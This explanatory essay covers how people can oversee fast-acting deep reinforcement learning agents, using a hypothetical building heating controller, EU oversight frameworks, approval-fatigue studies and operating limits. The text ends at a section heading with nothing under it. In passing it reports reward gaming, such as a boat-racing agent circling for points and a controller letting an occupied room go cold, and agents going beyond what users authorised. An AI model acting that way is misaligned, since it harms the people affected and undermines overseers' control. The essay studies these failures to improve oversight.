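# Human oversight of deep reinforcement learning systems that make many rapid decisions

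## What human oversight asks and why fast learning agents strain it

In human oversight of an AI system, people watch how the system behaves and step in when it goes wrong. Ethics guidelines and European law call for it as a safeguard against failures that technical measures miss. Oversight is easy to picture when a program advises and a person decides, as when a radiologist looks at the region software has marked on a scan and agrees or disagrees. It is much harder to picture when the program itself acts many times a minute, with nobody in between. Deep reinforcement learning produces such programs by training a neural network, through trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Companies have applied it to data-centre cooling, electronic trading and the timing of phone notifications.

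*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) gives the example of a system that monitors and adjusts a building's energy use. Such a system may make so many small decisions that nobody could practically review and change them, even after the fact. It may also be too complex and opaque for anyone to spot a mistake in time to intervene. The paper also considers larger uses, such as managing a city's resources, where one system might make hundreds of small decisions in a very short time. The concern has since spread beyond reinforcement learning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which covers today's AI agents in general, reports that users often cannot keep up with the demands of monitoring them in real time.

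*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It adds that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something must be done and enough control to do it. A fast agent puts both at risk, because a person may not grasp what the agent is doing, and by the time they do, it has taken several hundred more actions.

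### A building with 60 zones

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller runs the heating and cooling of a large building with 60 zones, each a room or group of rooms with its own setting. Once a minute, it chooses a new setting for every zone. If each zone's setting counts as one decision, the controller makes an average of one decision a second, or 60 a minute, 3,600 an hour and 86,400 a day.

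These figures are hypothetical. A real controller might well act less often, since rooms warm up slowly. But even if it chose one setting per zone every fifteen minutes, it would still make 5,760 decisions a day in the same building.

### How the agent learns and acts

Reinforcement learning runs in a cycle. The program, called an agent, receives an observation of its surroundings. In the building, this might be the 60 room temperatures, the number of people in each zone, the weather outside and the price of electricity. The agent then acts by sending out 60 settings. The building responds, and a minute later the sensors deliver a new observation, together with a number called the reward. Whittlestone and colleagues use the word "agent" only to mark that the human designer is one step removed from choosing each action, not to suggest that the program is aware or responsible.

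People write the formula for the reward. For the building they might choose:

reward for one minute = −(cost of energy) − w × (degrees outside the comfort range, added up over the occupied zones)

The weight w sets how much money a degree of discomfort is worth. Suppose the energy for one minute costs €1, three occupied zones are each one degree too cold, and w is 0.50. The reward is then −1 − 1.50, or −2.50. The formula scores the result but does not specify the right settings, so the agent has to discover them. Training pushes up the total reward over time, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, rather than the reward for any single minute. The agent can therefore do well by accepting a poor score now for a better one three hours later.

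The policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action. In early reinforcement learning, it was a large table with an entry for each possible situation, which a person could look up. Tables soon become impractical as problems grow. Even if the building controller had only five possible settings per zone, it could combine them in 5⁶⁰ ways each minute, roughly 9 followed by 41 zeros. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a many-layered mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its behaviour depends on adjustable parameters, and the largest networks have billions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters in small steps to favour outputs that lead to higher rewards.

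A network can also produce an action for a situation that never came up in training. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it faced board positions it had never encountered, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that its moves there were still at least as good as any human expert's. But this ability makes the agent harder to oversee. An overseer has no list of situations and responses to check in advance, and can learn almost nothing by reading the parameters one by one about what the controller will do on a cold Monday with the third floor half empty.

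The feedback is also less informative than short descriptions of the method suggest. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission, describes a reward signal that arrives at each decision and marks it as good or bad. Formally there is a reward at every step, but it may often be zero, and an agent may perform thousands of actions before it receives a reward that carries any information. Working out which of those actions earned the reward is the credit assignment problem, which Whittlestone and colleagues called still largely unsolved in 2021. Human reviewers face a version of the same problem. If the fourth floor is cold at nine in the morning, the cause may be any combination of several thousand settings from the night before.

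An agent that learns by trial and error learns to avoid a mistake by making it, which can cause harm outside a laboratory. An energy controller, for example, might cut a hospital's electricity before it learns not to. Designers therefore often train agents in a simulation first, although policies that work in simulation often transfer badly to the real world.

After training, the operator can either freeze the policy, which fixes its parameters, or let it keep learning in use. A frozen policy still adjusts the building's settings to the weather and to the people in the rooms, but the rule behind those adjustments no longer changes. With continual learning, the rule itself keeps changing, so what people learned about the controller in March may no longer hold in June. Whittlestone and colleagues expected the first deployments to be frozen. They also thought frozen agents would be confined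 to strictly regulated, static environments, and so assumed that most high-impact applications would need some continual learning. They give the example of a frozen robot arm that has learned to pick up one type of object at one place on a factory line, and most likely cannot cope when the object or the place changes.

### Why one setting is unlike a loan refusal

Whittlestone and colleagues observed that most AI in use when they wrote supported "existing, identifiable decisions" by people such as doctors, stockbrokers and lawyers. A loan refusal, for example, has an applicant, a date and a file. A second loan officer can read the file, reach an independent view and overturn the refusal. The applicant knows about the refusal and has reason to complain if it looks wrong. Refusing one applicant also doesn't change the next applicant's file.

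At 5:12 in the morning, the controller sends a setting to zone 17. No one requested it, and no one will be told about it. If it is slightly wrong, it might waste one watt-hour, about what a ten-watt lamp uses in six minutes, which is too little to justify a person's time. Errors this small are worth catching only when they add up. If every setting in the building wasted one watt-hour, the loss would be 86.4 kilowatt-hours a day and more than 31,000 a year.

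The setting also makes little sense on its own. According to the expert group's definition paper, an action may change the environment, so the system's sensors may detect something different next time. In the building, heating at five o'clock affects the settings at eight. Suppose the controller warms the walls and floors before dawn, while electricity is cheap, then relies on the stored heat when prices rise. A reviewer who looked only at 5:12 would see an empty room being heated, while one who looked only at 8:30 would see a full room with the heating off. Either might think the setting was a mistake, but both settings are part of a plan that works, and correcting one could spoil the other.

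An agent can also pursue the wrong goal through actions that each look normal. Whittlestone and colleagues describe an agent that played a boat-racing game and was rewarded for points, on the assumption that more points meant winning the race. The agent found that it could circle and knock over the same targets indefinitely, and it never finished. Any single turn of the boat would presumably have looked like ordinary steering. The same could happen with a heating controller. If the occupancy sensors tend to miss people who sit still, the reward formula above counts a quiet reading room as empty, and the controller earns more reward by letting it go cold, a fraction of a degree at a time. A week of temperatures from that room, or a complaint from someone sitting in it, would reveal the problem much faster than checking settings individually.

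So there is a case for moving overseers' attention from single decisions to patterns. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor how the system functions overall and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. But a few single actions matter by themselves. One wrong command to the ventilation of an operating theatre, for example, should not go unnoticed until someone reviews a weekly average. A fast agent can make both single errors of this kind and errors that show up in patterns, and the two call for different kinds of attention.

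### The 2019 Guidelines and their three modes

Fast learning agents strain the requirement for human oversight. The best-known European version of that requirement is in the ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements for a trustworthy system, starting with human agency and oversight. It names three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

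The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy communication issued the same day, defines all three forms of oversight. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human in command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They can also decide not to use it in a given situation, and ensure that someone can override its decisions.

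Speed affects the three forms of oversight differently. In the building, a decision cycle lasts one minute and contains 60 linked settings, so a human in the loop would face 1,440 cycles a day with 60 numbers in each. The Commission already acknowledges in its definition that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can still do the design work without time pressure, before the controller is switched on, but monitoring depends on whether the person at the screen can tell good behaviour from bad. Speed hardly affects a human in command. The building's manager can take an afternoon to decide whether to use the controller this winter, or to keep it out of the laboratory wing, but that decision gives the manager no control over what happens in zone 17.

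Whittlestone and colleagues describe the human in the loop as someone who can both oversee the system's overall activity and intervene in every decision. This combines two modes that the Commission's text separates. Fast agents undermine intervention in every decision far more than they undermine oversight of overall activity. Under the Commission's definitions, the paper's objection therefore applies fully to the mode that requires intervention in every decision, but only partly to the other two.

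The communication adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. This matters a great deal for fast agents, because it makes oversight one safeguard among several and lets the others partly compensate when oversight is limited. A building controller that nobody can follow minute by minute can still be used, but its owner must test it more extensively beforehand and govern it more strictly.

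It is unclear whether the owner can test the system adequately. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adequate methods for verifying the safety and reliability of deep reinforcement learning systems were lacking, even for systems that were no longer learning. If they were right, the rule shifts reliance from human oversight, which is weak for fast agents, to testing, which was also weak at the time. The rule is still sound as a statement of priorities, but it doesn't specify how much testing would be enough.

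The Guidelines were not binding, and the communication allows supervision to vary with the risk, so a program that suggests an unsuitable book needs less stringent supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer. Most building controllers presumably fall between these. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

### The White Paper's four forms

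The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document on future legislation, came ten months after the Guidelines and is more concrete. It says that the right type and degree of oversight may vary with the intended use and the effects on the people concerned, and it gives a non-exhaustive list of four forms that oversight could take. The table shows the Commission's own example of each form and what that form would mean for the 60-zone building.

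| Form of oversight | Example in the White Paper | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect | Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits | An operator approves settings before the controller sends them |
| The output takes effect at once, and a person can intervene afterwards | An AI system may process the rejection of a credit card application, but human review must be possible | An engineer goes through the record of past settings |
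| People monitor the system in operation and can intervene in real time and deactivate it | A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a human judges its operation unsafe | An operator watches a display and can switch the controller off |
| Designers impose operational constraints on the system | A driverless car stops operating in low visibility, when sensors may become less reliable, or always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead | Engineers fix a range of temperatures that the controller cannot leave |

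The White Paper uses benefits and credit card applications to illustrate the forms of oversight in which a person examines a particular output. Like loan refusals, these are identifiable decisions, and the applicant will notice the result. For monitoring and for constraints, the Commission's example is a driverless car, which steers and brakes continuously, much as the building controller heats and cools continuously. The White Paper draws no conclusion from this difference, but the controls it describes for the car are a stop button and a fixed distance, and nobody in the example approves each steering movement.

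The forms also differ in timing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) sorts oversight and control into design decisions before operation, operational decisions during it, and review after it. Under that scheme, approving a setting just before the controller executes it is part of operation, and only the constraints come before operation. Looking back over past actions counts as review even while the system is still running, so an engineer who reads last night's settings at ten in the morning is reviewing the controller, not monitoring it live.

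The argument for live intervention is that it can prevent harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) concentrates on real-time oversight because a human operator can still examine the system's behaviour and step in before its output takes effect. An operator may have days to do this for a benefits application, but has at most a minute to review all 60 of the building controller's settings.

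The White Paper proposed these measures only for high-risk applications. To count as high-risk, an application would generally have to belong to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and also be used in a way that is likely to create such risks. In the Commission's view, a flaw in a hospital's appointment system would not normally pose such risks, even though it is in the healthcare sector. By the same reasoning, the measures might not cover a controller that keeps offices at 21 degrees, but might well cover one that ventilates operating theatres. Both controllers raise the same practical question of how anyone could oversee them, although the stakes differ.

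### What the 2021 paper takes up and leaves open

Drawing directly on the Commission's White Paper, Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that it may be possible to keep meaningful oversight even if no human can explicitly approve every decision. People could review decisions after the system has made them, monitor the system in operation and intervene when necessary, or impose operational constraints in the design phase. These are the last three of the Commission's four forms of oversight. The list leaves out the first, validation beforehand, which would be impractical for the building because the system makes too many rapid decisions for a person to approve each one.

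The passage is awkward because, only two paragraphs earlier, the paper casts doubt on each of the three for the building. Reviewing decisions afterwards might be impractical because there are so many, and real-time intervention might fail because nobody can identify the mistakes. Constraints are possible, such as having the system turn itself off and alert a human when levels pass a threshold, but the paper questions whether this would be sufficient oversight. It does not reconcile these doubts with its later, hopeful list.

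Part of the tension goes away once the reasons for doubt are separated. One reason is that there are too many settings, arriving too fast, for a person to read them all. People can deal with this without understanding the network, by taking samples, looking at totals, or letting a simple program raise an alarm. Another reason is that the network is opaque. If an engineer cannot tell whether a pattern of heating is clever or faulty, having fewer patterns to check will not help much. A controller that made 86,400 transparent decisions a day might be easier to oversee than one that made ten inscrutable ones. The building has both difficulties, and the 2021 paper treats them together. The paper also covers agents that keep learning in use and agents that interact with one another, two further difficulties that need not be present.

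The tension also comes from the ambiguity of the word "review". If it means checking the controller's decisions one at a time, the sceptical passage is right, because the building's controller makes too many of them. If it means examining the controller's effect on temperatures, bills and comfort over a week, review seems feasible despite the number of settings. The paper does not define the term. Weekly review is more practical, but it is further from the traditional idea of a person checking a decision, and by the time the overseer sees a pattern, people in the reading room have already been cold for some days.

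Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that either measures of this kind are enough, or people should avoid deploying such systems until someone finds a more substantive form of oversight. They did not choose between the two. Five years later, Gaube and colleagues still list what to do when effective oversight is impossible or infeasible among the fundamental questions that need an answer. Whittlestone and colleagues expected that, as the systems improved, there would inevitably be economic reasons to hand over more decisions rather than wait for slow human input. They wanted people to think through the trade-off with human autonomy before those reasons grew stronger.

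## Approval by a person before the agent acts

In the strictest form of oversight, the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it before acting. This is impractical for the 60-zone building, but the arithmetic shows which slower agents a person could oversee this way.

### Ten reviewers for one building

Suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds to look at a proposed setting, compare it with the state of the room, and approve or reject it. The controller proposes 3,600 settings an hour, which take ten hours to review, so the building needs ten reviewers working at all times. That comes to 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays.

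Ten seconds is an assumption, but a recent experiment gives a similar figure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action took an average of 142.1 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, the building would need eight reviewers instead of ten. However, these participants blocked only 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Some of those actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but the requests were in plain language and much easier to judge than "zone 17, 21.5 degrees".

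Proposed settings also have to wait in a queue. All 60 arrive together at the start of the minute, and ten reviewers clear ten of them every ten seconds, so the average setting clears review after 35 seconds. That delay is acceptable for controlling a room, but the reviewers have no spare time. If each review takes eleven seconds instead of ten, the backlog grows by 327 settings an hour, and by the end of an eight-hour shift a new setting waits 48 minutes. By then a meeting may have filled the room, and the reviewer would be approving a setting chosen for conditions that no longer exist. The operator could discard outdated settings to keep the queue short, but then the controller would act less often than its designers intended.

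Adding reviewers shortens the queue but splits the decisions among more people. With ten reviewers, each sees about six zones a minute. If one rejects the early-morning heating in two zones while the others approve it elsewhere, the building runs on a combination of settings that neither the agent nor any person chose.

### How fast real systems decide

Some real controllers are much slower than the one in the example. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 values, including temperature targets and which machines to switch on. It cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the rule-based controller it replaced. *A Survey of Reinforcement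 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this evidence comes from two field experiments of about three months each, not a broad rollout.

One person could approve these decisions, which come every five minutes. Checking the 12 values in each decision at ten seconds a value would take two minutes, or 9.6 hours over a day, and the wages might well exceed the savings on energy. The approver would also see only the combination the agent chose from the 100,000 candidates it considers at every step.

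Fusion research needs far faster control than a chiller plant. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, away from its walls. According to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, a control system must adjust the coils' voltage thousands of times per second. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports the controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center built for this job. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar controller on a second real machine, where instabilities grow within milliseconds. For a case between the chiller plant and the tokamak, suppose a controller acts every half second.

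The table compares these intervals with the eight seconds that Yan's participants needed for one judgement.

| System | Time between decisions | Further decisions due during one eight-second judgement | Approval of every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller plant | 5 minutes, 12 values each | None | Possible for one person |
| The building example | 1 minute, 60 values each | None, but 60 values await judgement | Possible only for a team of eight to ten |
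| Hypothetical half-second controller | Half a second | About 16 | Impossible |
| Magnetic control of a real plasma | Less than a millisecond | More than 8,000 | Impossible |

A person can approve each action when the agent acts every few minutes or less often. When it acts between about every ten seconds and every few minutes, one person can approve a single simple value each time, but has time for little else. When it acts more often than that, a person can't approve each action. The fastest systems outpace even a simple reaction. People take roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and a plasma controller makes hundreds of adjustments in that time.

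The number of reviewers needed depends as much on how many valves a controller changes as on how often it changes them. One person could review every change if the controller adjusted one valve every minute, but 600 valves every five minutes would keep twenty people busy.

### Approving something larger than an action

A person who cannot approve each adjustment to a plasma can still choose its target shape and position before the experiment starts. Similarly, the building manager can approve a goal, a reward formula, a daily plan or a range of settings, and leave the individual settings to the agent. Checking every setting takes 240 hours of work a day, whereas a manager might spend fifteen minutes on a daily plan and an afternoon each season on the reward formula. The manager also sees less, and what they miss depends on which of the four they approve.

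A goal such as "keep occupied rooms comfortable at the lowest cost" is easy to approve because it leaves many details open. The reward formula is more exact. In the building's formula, the weight w prices each degree of discomfort at €0.50 per zone per minute. Suppose that keeping a draughty entrance hall one degree warmer costs €0.60 a minute. Leaving aside later effects, the controller earns more reward by letting the hall go cold, because it loses 0.50 instead of 0.60. A manager who approves the weight therefore also approves leaving a room cold whenever warming it by one degree would cost more than €0.50 a minute, without seeing a list of the rooms affected. The manager also can't tell from the formula whether the occupancy sensors work.

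A person could probably judge a plan for the day more easily, but a policy contains only a response to each new observation. To produce a plan, engineers would have to simulate the policy with the forecast weather and the expected number of people, then chart the resulting temperatures. The chart is only a prediction, and if clouds arrive unexpectedly at two o'clock, the agent will depart from it, as it should. The manager can allow such departures, in which case the approval covers less than it seemed to, or hold the agent to the plan and give up much of the benefit of a controller that reacts.

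People tend to forget that an agent's actions may differ from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. In the building, a person could approve a plan to "preheat the east wing from five", and a mislabelled sensor could still lead the controller to heat the west wing.

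As a compromise, the manager could approve a band, such as 20 to 22 degrees in occupied rooms, and let the agent choose any setting within it. The agent can then react to the clouds, and the manager knows the worst that any one setting can do. But the manager no longer sees which temperature the agent chooses for each room, or how the settings combine. If the agent raises all 60 zones from 20 to 22 degrees in the same minute, each setting is within its band, but together they might overload the building's electricity supply. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which concerns approval for language-model agents, describes the general problem that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

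### How people handle approval requests

The best data on approval come from language-model agents, which write code, manage files or book travel through long chains of actions. Developers now also train these agents by reinforcement learning, and many of them request the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. These agents are slow enough to wait for an answer, so any failure of approval must have causes other than speed.

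Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve nearly every request. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

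An experiment that Anthropic commissioned avoids this problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. One of the building's ten reviewers, checking six settings a minute, would reach 50 requests in just over eight minutes.

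Anthropic had a product to promote, because it was announcing in the article that an automated check would replace manual approval by default. The testers were also working on someone else's project, and people might check more carefully when protecting their own files. Still, the detection rate of 13.6% would have to rise a lot before approval became a dependable safeguard, and the decline over a session is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

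If attention runs out, asking more often can make things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this in a simulation, with no human subjects. In the model, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C set to 25, the reviewer catches everything up to request 25, half the dangers after 50 requests, and one in five from 65 onwards. Turan applied this to 125 possible actions of a coding agent, with a program that scored their risk and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the program sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64%, only 42% did.

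Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The set was also unusual because about two-thirds of its actions were dangerous. In a building where nearly every setting is fine, the exact optimum would be different. The mechanism still seems right, because each harmless request uses up some of the attention a person needs for dangerous ones.

Users also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced approval with monitoring. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive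 sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, conducted 18 interviews with software practitioners and surveyed 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These self-reports are probably flattering, given how few of the testers noticed a planted danger. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which is also the pace of the building's reviewers.

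Poor requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A building operator would have the same problem if the screen showed only the new setting, without the expected temperature, cost and effect on neighbouring rooms.

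Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of single actions, which shows that they were reading the plans. Users presumably rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, not because they spotted a danger, so the higher rate doesn't show that plan approval catches more harm.

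Moving approval up a level also requires people to commit in advance, which Yan found them reluctant to do. A second group of 35 participants set one standing rule, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them one at a time. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, about 20 percentage points fewer than the people who approved every action individually, and did not reliably save time. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rules did worse. For the building, it suggests that a manager who answers "ask me" to every question about bands and plans will go back to approving decisions one at a time.

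### Asking only about actions that matter

An obvious way to limit approval requests is to ask a person only when an action is risky or hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends checks that scale with an action's impact. Low-risk steps may need only a record and a later check, while high-impact steps generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. The paper also suggests steering agents towards reversible versions of an action, such as a draft or a dry run. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access.

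Irreversible actions seem to be rare, at least in software. Anthropic had a language model classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share may be very different for a controller, but if 0.8% of the building's settings needed approval, a person would get 691 requests a day, or about one every two minutes. At ten seconds each, these would take just under two hours, compared with 240 hours for approving every setting, but there would still be too many to think carefully about each one. A building manager would do better with a much shorter list of actions to approve, such as shutting down the ventilation of an operating theatre or switching off the heating in a wing during a frost. With ten such requests a day, the manager could spend ten minutes on each.

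An agent also has to request approval before it takes an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request made afterwards "notification rather than control". The agent therefore needs something harmless to do while it waits, such as keeping the theatre's ventilation running as before.

An approval system also has to sort the few important actions from the many routine ones. Rules can do this when people can list the dangerous actions beforehand. People often cannot do this for coding agents, so Anthropic uses a second language model as the approver. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. In an earlier test, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and it stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The model did better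 than the testers, but this arrangement replaces a person's judgement with a program's for nearly every action. A person is involved only after repeated blocks or when the agent asks.

An operator could also begin with a long list of actions that need approval and shorten it as the agent proves reliable. This makes sense if the operator judges reliability by how often reviewers found real faults and how serious those faults were. A long run of approvals is much weaker evidence, because a tired reviewer will also approve one action after another. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

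Sorting actions by reversibility can also miss harm that builds up from many small actions, which is a risk in a system that acts as often as the building's controller. Lowering one room's temperature by a tenth of a degree is easy to undo, so no sensible rule would require a person to approve it. But if the controller does this every minute on a freezing night, the room loses six degrees an hour, and a pipe may have burst by morning.

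## Limits set before the agent is put into use

A fixed lower limit on room temperature would prevent the burst pipe. If a program turns the heating up whenever a zone nears 12 °C, nobody has to notice that the agent has been lowering the temperature a tenth of a degree at a time. This is called an operating limit, which people set before the agent is put into use and a machine enforces afterwards. Operating limits suit fast agents mainly because they take no more work to write when the agent makes more decisions.

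Some limits are stricter than others. The loosest penalize bad outcomes or cap how often they happen on average. These limits shape the policy during training but don't restrain it afterward. Stricter limits act on the running agent, either removing some commands from its options or checking each command before it takes effect.

### A price on discomfort

The discomfort penalty in the building's reward formula is the loosest kind of limit, because a large enough saving outweighs any penalty. A manager who finds €0.50 a minute per degree too low could raise it to €5, which would keep the draughty entrance hall warm on most days. But if electricity became ten times as expensive for an hour, warming the hall would cost €6 a minute, and the agent would again let it go cold.

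In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured how the weight given to comfort affects an agent's behaviour. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, and trained agents to adjust the heat pump every fifteen minutes. The reward subtracted both the energy used and w times the number of degrees outside the comfort range, for twelve values of the weight w from 0.02 to 2. At low weights, the best-scoring policy was to leave the heating off, which left the house about seven degrees outside its comfort range on average over a two-week test. Energy use and comfort both changed most for weights between roughly 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, each further improvement in comfort required much more energy.

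A very high weight reduces violations but doesn't prevent them all. When the researchers raised w from 2 to 100, the two types of learned controller used 33% and 47% more energy. Violations fell from about 13 or 14 degree-hours per test to about 4 or 5 (one degree-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour). Some of the remaining violations were unavoidable because a test could begin with the house already outside its range.

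There is also no obvious way to choose the weight. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures whose weights researchers had chosen by trial and error. Luo and colleagues, who ran the chiller plants described earlier, found specific penalty values very hard to obtain and did not rely on them.

A badly designed reward can encourage harmful behavior. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learned controller for the cold-water valves that cool hotel rooms. They chose not to reward it for using less energy than a target, because it could have earned that reward by keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) also notes that penalties give no firm guarantee about any single decision.

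### A cap on the average

A constrained Markov decision process, a standard way of stating the problem mathematically, keeps reward and harm in separate accounts. The designer defines a cost c for each step, sets a cap d, and looks for the policy that solves:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes of weather, occupancy and chance. Under this formula, no saving in energy can justify an expected cost above d.

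The cap limits only the average, so violations can still be concentrated in one zone or on one day. Suppose the cost counts the settings that leave a zone outside its permitted range, and the designer allows an average violation rate of 1%. With 86,400 settings a day, d is 864. All 864 violations could fall in the same zone, which would then be outside its range for 14.4 hours a day. A policy could also meet the cap with 99 perfect days followed by one day when every zone was out of range all the time. If that were the coldest day of the winter, the pipes could burst.

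To train such a policy, designers commonly use a multiplier, λ, as a penalty weight that adjusts itself:

λ ← λ + η × (estimated total cost − d), but never below zero

The algorithm trains the policy for a while with the current λ, estimates the violations, then updates λ and repeats. λ rises if violations exceed the cap, which makes the policy more cautious, and falls if they are below it. η sets the size of each adjustment. The designer chooses how much harm to accept and no longer has to guess the right weight.

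Setting d to zero does not rule out harm if no policy can meet that limit. When Liebeskind and colleagues tried it, no policy could, because the simulated house sometimes started outside its range and had no cooling. The multiplier therefore rose to the researchers' maximum of 100 in all ten training runs, which turned the intended hard limit into a penalty with a very large weight.

The strict limit also increased energy use. Compared with an ordinary penalty of weight 2, one type of learned controller used 33% more energy and reduced degree-hours of violation by 43%, while the other used 30% more energy for a reduction of only 11%. Both used more energy than the simple, non-learning controller that came with the simulation, although they kept the house in its temperature range much better. A controller that planned ahead with a model of the house used just 7% more energy for a 33% reduction.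 These figures come from one simulated house, and those for the learned controllers depend on the chosen maximum of 100, so they are a poor guide to how much more energy a strict limit would use elsewhere.

### Commands the agent cannot send

A designer who wants to be certain that an agent never issues a command can remove it from the agent's options. Suppose the network scores every temperature setting from 16 to 26 degrees. A short program can delete every setting outside 20 to 22 before it picks the one with the highest score. It can also delete the command that shuts down the operating theatre's ventilation. The agent can't choose a deleted command, however much reward it would earn.

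Limits can also apply to the size of a change. The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built chooses how far to open each valve, from 0 to 100%, every five minutes. A fixed rule allows a move of at most 10 percentage points at a time:

new command = last command + proposed change, cut to between −10 and +10

If a valve is 30% open and the agent proposes 80%, the system opens it to only 40%. The rule that limits the change has no adjustable parameters, so further training cannot weaken it.

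A program can guarantee that an agent's commands stay within set limits, but not that they have the intended result. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees won't warm a room if the radiator is broken. Luo and colleagues therefore treated commands and results separately. Their agent had to respect 59 limits on its commands, which a program could guarantee, and 24 limits on measured conditions, such as water temperature, for which compliance could only be predicted.

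Limits on individual commands also don't prevent harmful combinations of commands. Engineers could add a limit on the building's total heating power, but then the heat allowed in zone 17 would depend on how much power the other 59 zones were using.

### A shield for one room

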